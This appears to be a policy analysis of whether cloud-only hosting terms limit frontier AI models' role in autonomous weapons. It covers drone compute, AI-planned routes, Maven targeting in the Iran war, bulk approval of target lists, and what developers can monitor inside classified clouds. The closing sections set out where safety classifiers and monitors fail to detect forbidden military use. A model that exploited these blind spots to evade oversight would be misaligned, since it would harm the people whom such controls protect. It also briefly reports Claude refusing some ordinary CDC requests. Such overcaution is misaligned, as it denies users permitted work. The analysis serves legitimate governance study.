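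new hovering power = 110 × (1.3 ÷ 1.0)^1.5 ≈ 163 watts

The computer itself draws 40 watts, which brings the total to about 203 watts and reduces the flight time to 22 minutes. If the computer ran at 130 watts throughout, the flight would last about 15 minutes.

These round numbers are only illustrative, but they show that running a large model on board would considerably shorten a small drone's flight, though it is not impossible. The shorter flight could be acceptable for a drone that only needs ten minutes in the air. A drone could also leave the model idle for most of the flight and run it only for a few decisions.

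Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. The T5000 module is only 100 by 87 millimetres, and Nvidia (2026) supplies it with a metal plate and a heat pipe to carry heat away from the chip. The drone's builder still has to get the heat from the plate into the air. The wind from the rotors helps, but a case sealed against rain and dust makes cooling harder. A chip that gets too hot slows itself down, so a model may run much more slowly on a hot day than it did in the laboratory.

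Larger machines can carry much bigger computers. Nvidia sells car developers a Thor-based computer kit that draws 350 watts and weighs about 6.2 kilograms. That is six times the weight of the quadcopter, but a car can carry it easily. The power figures below are rough engineering estimates, and designs vary widely.

| Platform | Rough power supply | What could plausibly run on board |
| --- | --- | --- |
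| Small quadcopter | About 100 watts, nearly all needed for flight | A model of up to a few billion parameters, or a larger one on short flights |
| Large uncrewed aircraft | Several kilowatts of electricity | One or more Thor-class computers, enough for about 120 billion parameters |
| Ground vehicle | Several kilowatts, more if it is electric or hybrid | The same, or a small server |
| Ship | Hundreds of kilowatts or more | Racks of data-centre servers, enough for a model as large as Mistral Large 4 |

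"Edge" covers everything in this table, so a claim about what can run at the edge means little without a specific platform. A quadcopter can't carry a trillion-parameter model, regardless of the contract, but a ship can, and it could use the model to direct drones over a short radio link without a satellite or a distant data centre. A cloud-only term therefore adds the most restriction for ships, trucks and large aircraft, where the hardware limits are weak.

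Frontier weights are among a developer's most valuable property, so the developer also has its own reason to keep them off a weapon that an enemy might recover. It would probably be reluctant to rely on encryption, because the enemy would have time to take the machine apart. Some frontier models might therefore stay in the data centre even if no contract required it.

### How developers shrink a model

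Developers have several ways to make a model smaller or faster, and they often combine them. The simplest is to store each parameter less precisely. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters and quadruples the maximum speed. Rounding to 8 bits usually reduces accuracy a little and rounding to 4 bits somewhat more, while going lower can reduce it severely, especially in small models. Mistral AI publishes its 675-billion-parameter model in a 4-bit version, so it presumably considers the loss acceptable. However, a model with a good average test score can still make errors on rare inputs, and these matter more in a weapon than in a chatbot.

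Pruning removes the weights, or whole layers of weights, that contribute least to the output. Developers usually then train the smaller model a little more to recover some of the lost accuracy. Removing scattered weights just sets them to zero, which saves little time because most chips multiply by zero as slowly as by any other number. Nvidia's chips can skip zeros that follow a regular pattern, so Nvidia labels Thor's headline speed of 2,070 trillion operations a second as "sparse". A model without that pattern runs at about half that speed, and the estimate above for taking in a picture uses the lower figure.

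Distillation trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and sometimes on the teacher's worked reasoning. Google used it for its hosted robot model. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to train students based on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. In Epoch AI's table, the 32-billion-parameter student scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, a test of very hard science questions. Qwen's own model of that size, released four months earlier, scored 47%.

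Smaller students lose more accuracy, and DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter student scored only 48% on the same test. Both students scored 74% on MMLU-Pro, a broader set of exam questions, so a student can match a larger one on familiar material and still fall well behind on harder problems. By May 2025, a student with only 8 billion parameters, distilled from a newer version of R1, had made up the loss, scoring 61% on GPQA Diamond. At 4 bits, its weights would take up about 4 GB.

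Mistral Small 4 is fast for its size because it uses only 4 of its 128 blocks of weights, called experts, for each token. Two models that Qwen released in April 2025 help show how this method, known as sparse activation, affects accuracy. They had almost the same total size, but one used all its roughly 33 billion parameters for each token and the other only about 3 billion. The sparse model read about a tenth as many parameters per token and scored a few points lower, with 62% against 67% on GPQA Diamond and 78% against 80% on MMLU-Pro.

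Sparse activation suits a machine with plenty of memory but limited bandwidth, such as Thor, but it is much less useful on a small drone because the idle experts still take up memory. Some of the progress in running large models efficiently has come from sparse activation, so not all of it carries over to small platforms.

The same caution applies to falling prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year for frontier models, on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes the fall to better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces. Competition and cheaper data-centre chips can lower prices without making it easier to run a model on a drone, which can't carry those chips.

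### The lag on a single graphics card

Epoch AI estimated that a single consumer graphics card (such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which costs under $2,500) could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. The data end in August 2025, and the lag may have changed since then.

Its table illustrates the estimate. In July 2025, the South Korean company LG released EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 74% on GPQA Diamond and 82% on MMLU-Pro. About seven months earlier, in December 2024, OpenAI's leading reasoning model, o1, had scored 75% and 84% on the same tests. EXAONE 4.0's weights take up 16 GB at 4 bits each.

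The shrinkage is even larger over a longer period. In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. Eighteen months later, Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 57.5% with 15 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-4 if Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 is right. But users rated Phi-4's answers slightly lower than GPT-4's in blind comparisons on the LMArena website.

Models that can run on a single graphics card usually lag behind the best hosted models of the same date, although they keep catching up with earlier hosted models. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-20B, a 22-billion-parameter model, within a day or so of GPT-5. The smaller model scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 85% for GPT-5.

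Whether an onboard model has to match the newest frontier model depends on the task. When two sides are competing to plan an operation, the side with the better model may gain an advantage, so last year's performance may not be good enough. But a drone that has to read a road sign only needs a model that can read the sign, even if newer models are much better at other tasks.

The lag is probably longer for drones than for graphics cards. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be somewhat longer. None of the scores in its table measures how well a model flies a drone or interprets video. An RTX 5090 is also a poor stand-in for an on-board computer, because Nvidia rates it at 575 watts, more than five times what the quadcopter in the example needed to hover.

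The card's memory is a better guide to what a robot could run on board. The card has 32 GB, the same as the coming T3000 module, so the two can hold the same models. The card can read its memory between six and seven times as fast, so a robot with a T3000 could have the same capability but would run the models much more slowly.

### On-board models in robots and cars

The main part of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics system ran in a data centre, but the company has also built versions that run entirely on the robot. The first of these appeared in June 2025 and was built on Gemma, Google's family of small models. Google's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* (2025) claimed that it performed about as well as the flagship Gemini Robotics model at coping with unfamiliar situations and following instructions.

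The second version followed in July 2026. Parada (2026) explained in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that many robots have to work without a network delay or an internet connection. The new model can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares the first and second versions on robots that neither had encountered before the last stage of training. On the SO101, the second version's success rate rose from 7% to 53% with more hours of training per task, while the first reached only 7%. On a robot made by Dexmate, the second version reached 76% and the first 33%. The first version may have matched the flagship on Google's own benchmark, but it adapted poorly to new hardware.

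Google DeepMind says the second version still struggles with tasks unlike those in its training and with robots that have many joints. The company tested the model mainly on standing two-armed robots and puts moving platforms outside its scope, so the results offer little direct evidence about drones. They do show that a developer can fit a useful, fairly general robot model on board within a year or so of building the hosted one.

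Google DeepMind's new family includes a separate reasoning model that does not run on the robot. It plans tasks lasting several minutes, and developers reach it through Google's online services. The company recommends connecting the on-board model to a reasoning model of this kind, so that the larger system can judge whether an instruction is safe. A robot that loses its connection could lose that check but still be able to act. Google DeepMind gives the on-board model only to selected testers, which suggests it sees some need to control who has it.

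Self-driving cars are a much larger example. Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported more than 200 million miles of fully autonomous driving in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Its cars can't wait for a response from a data centre before they brake, so the driving software has to run on board.

Waymo uses distillation to get a capable model on board its cars. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains large teacher models, which are too big to make real-time decisions on a vehicle. It then trains smaller student models to imitate them and puts the students in the cars. A separate onboard safety system checks each path the student generates. Waymo uses the same method for its simulator, because the teachers are too big to simulate hundreds of millions of miles even in the cloud.

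The teacher models draw on a frontier model, Google's Gemini, which was used to help train a vision-language model in Waymo's system. The vision-language model contributes general knowledge about rare events. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, it can suggest another route even if the lane is physically clear. Waymo designs its on-board software to mirror the structure of the larger system, so the cars presumably carry a smaller version of this model too.

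Nvidia sells other carmakers a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which developers can use as a teacher to label driving data and train smaller models for their cars. Nvidia says the model's weights take up 22 GB and recommends running it on a data-centre chip. At 16 bits per parameter, 22 GB would hold about 11 billion parameters, so Alpamayo 1.5 is small compared with frontier models.

Waymo does not publish how large its student models are or how much worse they perform than their teachers. Its record also comes from cities it has mapped in detail, and its cars carry cameras, radar and laser scanners. A cheap drone over unfamiliar ground has few of these advantages, and it may face people who are trying to deceive it. But Waymo's experience makes it hard to argue that a machine must carry a frontier model to act independently in a complicated place, because a smaller model can be enough if its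 makers train it well for one job.

### Perception without a general model

Most drones don't need a model as capable as the one needed by a robot that folds laundry or a car that drives itself through a city. A drone may only have to recognise a few types of object, follow one of them, estimate its own position and avoid obstacles. Engineers usually use small specialised models for these tasks, which can't hold a conversation or explain a scene.

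A detector, a vision model that marks certain kinds of object in a picture, may have around 10 million parameters. At 8 bits each, they take up 10 megabytes, a thousandth of the space that the 20-billion-parameter model needs at 4 bits. A cheap computer can run a detector like this many times a second. The drones in Ukraine that use vision models on a Raspberry Pi are one example. Civilian products work similarly. According to Nvidia, its customer SandStar runs a smart-shop system on an 8 GB module, and another customer, NoTraffic, runs its road-traffic monitoring system on the older Jetson TX2 NX.

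A small model can even beat a large one at a simple task, as Park and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model did at following a moving target. That model ran on a server, but one of its size needs only about 1 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and could plausibly run on a drone. Mistral AI sells small general models for similar hardware, and its *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists versions with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

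Waymo's experience suggests that splitting the work among specialised models can go too far. Waymo says that self-driving companies began with separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights, which became impossible to maintain as the service grew. It now prefers fewer, larger models, though each is still specialised for driving. It also found vision-language models too slow for direct control and poor at spatial reasoning, so it uses their output to inform faster software. A general model adds the most in situations that nobody anticipated, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

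A battlefield has many such situations. A detector trained on pictures of military trucks may reliably find a truck but fail to detect that the people around it are surrendering, or that the truck is carrying villagers away from the fighting. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on these facts. A larger model might detect more of them, although Amodei did not think the frontier models of early 2026 were reliable enough to be trusted with the decision to attack.

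An armed force that can't run a frontier model on a drone can still build an autonomous weapon around an object detector. The weapon would be worse at understanding a scene, but the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't require that, and a model of a few megabytes can be enough to meet the definition.

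## What a hosted model can contribute without leaving the cloud

A detector of a few megabytes can be enough to make a weapon autonomous, but someone first has to train it, write the drone's other software and decide where to send the drone. A frontier model in a data centre can help with all of this. A hosting rule limits where inference happens but not where the outputs go. In the earlier formula, y = f(x, w), the host keeps w but sends y to the user as a file or message, which the user can copy and load onto any machine.

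A host can close a user's account to stop new outputs, but it can't recall the old ones, just as a developer can't recall a copy of its weights. An output is much less useful than the weights, though, because it answers only one request. If a bridge on a planned route is gone, for example, the user has to ask the host for a new route.

Four kinds of output could matter for a drone or robot.

| Output of the hosted model | What the platform carries | Link to the hosted model during the mission |
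| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan | A route or a list of tasks | None |
| Software | A finished program | None |
| Training data | A smaller model that learned from the data | None |
| Orders | Software that can carry out each order | Needed for every new order |

The argument that an enemy can jam the link applies only to the last row, because in the others the hosted model finishes its work before the platform sets off. OpenAI's red line is about using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, so whether it covers these uses depends on which of the outputs count as directing.

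### Plans uploaded before departure

The clearest example of an uploaded plan comes from Mars. NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned with Anthropic's Claude, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover for NASA. A signal took about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody could steer the rover live.

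Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, fixed places where the rover starts a new set of instructions. For these drives, Claude worked from orbital images and slope data. It identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, built a path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work. The engineers ran the resulting commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars.

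JPL says the AI created the route without input from human route planners. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that the engineers then made minor changes. At one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more finely there. The two accounts are compatible if JPL means the first draft of the route.

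Perseverance did not need Claude's weights or a connection to Claude to make the drive. It would still have made the drive if Anthropic had closed JPL's account after the upload. The rover did need some autonomy of its own, which its navigation system provides by steering it around obstacles between waypoints.

A plan for driving on Mars is unusually reliable because the boulders there don't move. A battlefield drone's plan could be out of date within minutes if it concerned vehicles, but might hold for days if it concerned a bridge or a fixed radar station.

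Claude arguably directed the rover, since it chose most of the path, although the engineers could have rejected its choices. A model that finds a safe route for a weapon to a target that an officer has chosen is navigating. If the model also chooses the target and nobody reviews the plan, it is directing the attack, even though it stopped running before take-off.

The host could notice some of this, because the maps and instructions pass through its machines, but it may not be able to tell from a route request what the aircraft will carry. A cloud-only term would permit the plan either way. The law of war would still bind the commander who used the plan, and the Pentagon's directive would still require the weapon to allow appropriate human judgement.

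### Software that runs on the platform

The Mars plan was also a small piece of software. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote it in Rover Markup Language, a programming language NASA developed for an earlier rover mission. A list of waypoints fixes the machine's route in advance, but a program for following a vehicle can respond to situations its author never saw. Such a program could run for years without contacting the model that wrote it.

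There is little public evidence on military use of AI-written software. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, considers whether the Pentagon uses tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code to write software for Maven, its main targeting system. Neither the government nor its contractors have explicitly said that it does. In March 2026, Emil Michael said that Claude had "a good use case on coding" and that OpenAI's Codex was "coming up strong". CSIS infers that the government is at least considering AI-written code.

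Maven does not run on drones, so even confirmation would be only indirect evidence. But many technology companies say AI agents, supervised by human engineers, now do most of their programming, and it would be surprising if drone makers were a complete exception.

A model that writes a drone's tracking program helps build the drone but does not fly it. The model doesn't choose particular targets unless the program includes a rule for choosing them. The host can read the code but may not be able to tell how it will be used, because the same code could follow a cyclist for a film crew or a truck for an army.

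The directive suits this case better than a hosting rule does, because its testing requirements apply to the finished weapon whether a person or an AI model wrote the code.

### Data for training an on-board model

A hosted model can provide examples for training an on-board model. It can label real pictures, for instance by marking which ones contain a truck, or generate synthetic examples of scenes that are hard to photograph. Training on these examples gives the on-board model some of the hosted model's knowledge without putting the hosted model's weights on the platform. Distillation is one way to transfer knowledge like this.

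Flaherty's *Swarm control* describes how engineers at Scout AI, an American defence company founded in 2024, use a cloud tool to review and correct transcripts of spoken notes from field tests. The tool matches each note to the video and vehicle data recorded at the same moment. Models of the type Scout AI builds learn from such combinations how to turn a camera image and a written instruction into movement. Nominal, which makes the tool, says the resulting system can act without communications or satellite positioning.

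Neither account mentions a hosted frontier model. They show that training data for an on-board military model can pass through the cloud, but people may have produced all the labels. Waymo's use of Gemini to help train a model for its self-driving cars is a closer example of what a hosted frontier model can contribute, though it is civilian.

Training data can affect how a drone classifies every target it later considers, even though it doesn't direct the drone to any particular one. If a hosted model wrongly labels some ambulances as army trucks, every drone trained on those labels may repeat the mistake. The host would probably notice a request to label 100,000 aerial pictures, but the request might not reveal a military purpose, because farmers and mapmakers also need labelled aerial pictures.

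A cloud-only term doesn't cover a separate model trained on the hosted model's outputs, because that model has its own weights. The developer could separately forbid customers from using the outputs to train models for weapons, but it would have trouble checking how customers used them. Testing the trained model before use is more likely than such checks to reveal dangerous errors.

### Orders to machines that act locally

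In February 2026, Scout AI (2026) released a video of its software, the Fury Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, commanding a ground vehicle and several drones in central California. A commander gave Fury an objective in ordinary language. Fury drew up a plan, submitted it for approval, and then gave each machine its task. When one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others. According to New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones*, the drones destroyed the target, and Fury then assessed the damage.

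Fury sends its orders to each machine's existing control software, which keeps the machine stable and moving. Park and colleagues' hosted models did best in a similar arrangement, where one model commanded others. But in its announcement, Scout AI doesn't give any model's size or say where the orchestrator ran. The company advertises software that can "deploy at the edge" and work over poor communications. The film is therefore evidence that a language-based model can coordinate a strike, but not that one did so from a data centre.

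This account also comes from the company that makes the product. New Atlas noted that many promised breakthroughs don't perform as advertised, and that such software might invent plans detached from reality. The Pentagon is nonetheless interested, and in November it announced progress on its own programme to let one operator direct a mixed fleet, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

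Scout AI has described the human role in two ways. Its February announcement said a human operator remained "in the loop for supervision". A later account of the company's progress, in Intelligence Community News, called the demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". Both descriptions could be accurate, because the Pentagon counts a weapon as autonomous even when an operator can watch and override it. But the system might be only semi-autonomous if the commander had already picked out that particular vehicle.

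The commander approved a plan before the mission, but Fury kept adjusting it as the situation changed. That approval doesn't necessarily cover each later change. A person might agree to a search of one road and never learn that the software had moved the drones to another.

Orders are the clearest case of directing among the four kinds of output. They are also the easiest for a host to notice and stop, because the platforms must keep sending the model information during the mission. If the Pentagon counted the distant model as part of the weapon system, most autonomous versions would need the directive's senior reviews. A cloud-only term wouldn't prevent a hosted model from giving orders, but the link could be jammed and the host could end the service.

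### Target analysis in the war with Iran

American forces already use a hosted model to analyze targets, and its output goes to people rather than machines. The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS.

The data company Palantir builds Maven, which puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on a single map. Vision models mark possible targets in the images and video. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects one, compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and orders the attack from the same screen. Claude, running on classified networks, supplied the system's language-model functions.

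These functions let analysts question the system in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said language models could also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. An unnamed official at the agency that analyses satellite imagery said such models made targeting five times faster, in addition to a tenfold gain from computer vision. Both spoke to the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book CSIS cites.

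News organisations have described Claude's role differently. The Decoder relayed a *Washington Post* report that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argued that Claude does not itself recommend targets. It described Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts, many of them older than language models, work together.

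Both accounts can be right, since the *Post* was describing the whole system. A hosted language model was part of a system that proposed and ranked targets for real attacks, but how much Claude contributed to the choice of any particular target is not publicly known.

In September, Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic in Maven, and that an appeals court in Washington had upheld Anthropic's supply-chain designation, in conflict with the August ruling in California. If the Italian newspaper is right about Maven, a company with a cloud-only term now supplies a model for targeting support. That wouldn't breach the term, because the model can support targeting from the data centre.

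Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* in The Morung Express.

The targeting process gives people several chances to catch a mistake. As Defense One describes it, a commander asks for options, and intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, such as schools. Other staff match weapons to targets, a lawyer advises the commander, and planners turn the results into orders for military units. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets.

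These steps did not prevent an attack on a girls' school in Minab that killed 175 people on the first day of the war. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database, according to a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon's investigation relayed in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

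The available reporting doesn't show that AI decided to attack the school. A wrong database entry could have led to the same strike without any language model. But officials familiar with the investigation also blamed shortened timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, so the speed that makes Maven valuable may have left people less time to find the error.

If people really choose the targets, a model that helps them isn't directing the strike. The host might notice that a request concerns targets, but it can't tell from the request how carefully an officer will read the answer. According to Il Foglio, administration officials have accused Anthropic of triggering Claude's safeguards during the operation to capture Maduro. That would show that a host's safeguards can interfere with military work, but the officials are on one side of a legal dispute.

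When a hosted model helps select targets, the rules for the people using it matter most. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the Pentagon used AI at any stage of target selection and how it checked the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. Detailed answers would reveal more about the safeguards than the model's location does.

### Approving a list in bulk

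Suppose a hosted model ranks 200 targets and an officer approves the whole list in 20 minutes, an average of six seconds per target. Drones then attack the targets without further contact with the officer or the model.

The Pentagon could call the drones semi-autonomous because a person has formally selected every target, even though the officer may have done little more than start the attack. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

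The number of mistaken attacks depends on how many errors the officer catches:

expected mistaken attacks = targets on the list × share that are wrong × share of errors missed

Responsible Statecraft reports a 10% false-positive rate for Lavender, a system that Israel used to identify alleged militants in Gaza. At that rate, a list of 200 names would contain about 20 mistakes. An officer who caught 90% of them would leave two, and one who caught half would leave ten. An officer with six seconds to check each name probably wouldn't catch many.

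A useful review needs evidence that doesn't come from the same record as the recommendation, and more time alone wouldn't provide it. An officer who spent ten minutes reading the Minab database entry would still have read that the school was a military site. Recent satellite images showed a playground and a separate entrance, which could have revealed the error.

A large number of strikes doesn't prove that officers approved them in bulk. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war, or about 342 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. If each target needed half an hour of review, 22 people working eight-hour shifts could review a day's targets. Staff may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. Whether reviewers had half an hour for each target is not public.

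The officer's approval can also go out of date. If the list includes a truck that was in a village an hour ago, and people have since gathered around it, the drones have no way to check whether the attack is still justified. And if an entry covers any launcher in an area, the drones select the individual targets, which makes them autonomous under the Pentagon's definition no matter how long the officer spent on the list.

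A cloud-only term permits all of this, and the contract language OpenAI published might too, if a quick approval counts as human control. A contract could instead require an officer to decide on each target separately, with a record of the evidence the officer saw. An investigator could then check whether the officer had exercised any judgement.

Such checks also need staff and funding. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May that the Pentagon's programme for reducing civilian harm had lost staff and that funding for its data system had ended, according to Military Times. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the same hearing that the military had limited ability to determine whether AI was contributing to the improper targeting of civilians.

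### Maps, design tools and targets

One objection is that this reasoning is too broad, since it would make a weather service part of a weapon whenever its forecast contributed to an attack. Armies use maps to plan attacks and engineers use design software to build missiles, but nobody says that the mapmaker or the software company directs the missile.

The objection holds for contributions in general, but some outputs leave more for people to decide than others. Someone using a road map must still decide whom to attack, when and with what. A tracking program may let its user choose the target. An officer given a ranked list with coordinates accepts or rejects each entry, and when an order goes straight to a drone, there may be nothing left for anyone to decide. The case that the model is directing the weapon is stronger when its output is more specific and gets less human review.

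By this standard, maps and design tools don't direct weapons, but a target list that an officer approves without reading it plausibly does. The same list can therefore be harmless support in one headquarters and close to an order in another, depending on what the officer does with it, which the host usually can't see.

The test works less well for training data, which doesn't specify a target but can affect what a drone treats as one. Calling this "directing" would stretch the word, and would also make the people who compiled an ordinary picture collection responsible for weapons they had never heard of. But a rule about directing weapons would not cover the data's influence. The Pentagon would have to find mistakes in the data by testing the drone trained on it.

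## Who controls a model inside a classified cloud

Much of the case for cloud hosting depends on the host's ability to notice a suspicious request or close a user's account. The developer is the host when the model runs on its own servers, but in a classified cloud, a cloud company or the government runs the machines, and the developer may see none of the requests. OpenAI says it runs its own safety stack there and can check that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic told two courts in 2026 that it could not see how people used Claude or switch the model off once the Pentagon had deployed it.

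### What the developer can see and change

The table shows the usual arrangement for three kinds of hosting. A contract can give the developer more access or less.

| | Developer's own servers | Partner's government cloud | Isolated classified cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logs of requests | The developer keeps them, within its privacy terms | The cloud company or the customer usually keeps them | They stay inside, where only cleared people with permission can read them |
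| Updates | The developer can change the model at any time | The developer supplies a new version and the partner installs it | Cleared staff bring in a new version, which the cloud company and the government test first |
| Classifiers | The developer runs and changes them | The partner or the developer runs them | They work only if someone installs them inside, and their results may stay there |
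| Suspension | The developer can close an account within minutes | The developer has to go through the partner | The developer can withhold new versions, but someone inside has to switch off the running copy |

The table omits the model's trained refusals because they are part of the weights and work in all three places. In 2025, the U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic learned of the problem and fixed it with its partners and the government, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In an isolated cloud, Anthropic would have depended on a cleared user to report the problem, and any fix to the model itself would have had to pass government tests.

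### What Anthropic could see

The 27 August order is the best public evidence of what a developer can do inside a classified network. Anthropic had sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon's main argument was that the company might interfere with Claude during a military operation. The court therefore had to establish whether Anthropic could.

It relied largely on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and its part in the deployment ends there. It can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't access, alter or shut down a model that is already running. It can't send a small update either. It has to train a replacement model, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before approving. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests.

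Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing its ban on lethal autonomous warfare, which the court called a "purely contractual limit".

Anthropic made the same argument in Washington, where it was challenging a second designation. Axios reported in April that Anthropic's filing there said the company had no visibility into the deployed model and no "kill switch" for it.

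Anthropic had a strong reason to present itself as powerless, since its defence was that it could not sabotage Claude. The government had an equally strong reason to prove otherwise, and it had access to the systems, but it offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said in a declaration on 17 March that the company would be reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk that Anthropic might supply a tampered update. The government's lawyers then told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

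Amodei's public remarks also suggest that Anthropic knows little about how the military uses Claude. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in the strike on the Iranian girls' school, he said he did not know.

### OpenAI's claim to run its safety stack

OpenAI describes its own deployment very differently. In its February post, it said it would run the safety stack itself, keep "full discretion" over it and update its classifiers. Security-cleared engineers would work with the government, and cleared safety researchers would be "in the loop". OpenAI also criticised other developers for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work, a description that fits what Anthropic later told the courts.

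The two accounts are compatible because they concern different contracts. Anthropic's experience shows what happens when a developer hands over a model and leaves. OpenAI could do better by putting its classifiers and cleared staff inside the classified network, where the staff could read the alerts and tell the company's managers as much as secrecy rules allow. None of this is technically difficult, but every step needs the Pentagon's permission.

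A contract document dated 27 February partly supports OpenAI. It provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region. According to The Intercept, however, their job is to help government staff set up and use the system. An engineer doing this work may notice a forbidden use, but would not necessarily have the authority to inspect the logs. A national security lawyer consulted for the Astral Codex Ten guest post was very sceptical that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff be meaningfully involved in sensitive work.

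Amodei was harsher in a memo to his employees, which the news site The Information published and the court described. He dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". His opinion is weak evidence because he was writing about a rival within hours of losing his own contract, but he knew what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI may block a request that the government considers lawful. thezvi argued that both sides cared so much about the phrase "all lawful use" because they believed it would bar a developer from building a safety stack that deliberately refused lawful requests. Under that reading, OpenAI's classifiers could enforce the law but not the company's own red lines, unless the contract made an exception. OpenAI's claim to full discretion implies such an exception, but the company has not published one.

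The Pentagon also has reasons to resist the control OpenAI describes. Michael complained that a supplier such as Anthropic might change or switch off a system troops were using. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If OpenAI can tighten a classifier during an operation, it has some of the power Michael objected to. The White House's June memorandum, which requires agencies to prevent companies from materially changing such systems without government approval, probably applies to an important classifier as well as to the model. OpenAI might then still run its classifiers but need approval to make them stricter.

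### What a classifier can detect

A classifier receives the request, the answer and usually some information about the account, such as how often it sends requests. It can therefore detect activities that leave a pattern in the traffic. Even a simple program could distinguish a person reading intelligence reports from software steering a drone. The person might send 30 requests in an hour, at irregular intervals and in different words. The software, at one request a second, would send 3,600, each with a new camera image and the same instructions, and the answers would be short commands or positions instead of paragraphs.

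Judging single requests is harder because forbidden ones are rare. Suppose a military network sends a million requests a day, of which 100 belong to a forbidden use. A classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

share of alerts that are correct = 95 ÷ (95 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

Someone would have to go through about 1,100 alerts a day to find the 95 that matter. Reviewing whole sessions instead of single requests makes a steering loop much easier to detect, because the loop would produce thousands of similar requests from one account. It helps less with a target list, which might take only one request.

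The pattern also shows the activity but not its purpose. A drone surveying flood damage would send the same stream of aerial pictures as one carrying a bomb, and armed forces fly many unarmed drones. Unless the request mentions a weapon, the classifier cannot reliably tell the two apart. An engineer with a security clearance who knows what the unit does could resolve many of these cases, so there is good reason to have people as well as software inside the network.

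No classifier can tell from a request whether a person will review the answer. The customer's software could report each approval back to the host, and the host could then look for missing approvals or for hundreds that arrived seconds apart. But these reports would show only that someone had pressed a button. OpenAI's red line on directing autonomous weapons depends on whether a person reviews the answer, so its classifiers can't fully verify compliance, however well they work. They could plausibly verify compliance with a narrower rule, such as a ban on continuous control of a vehicle.

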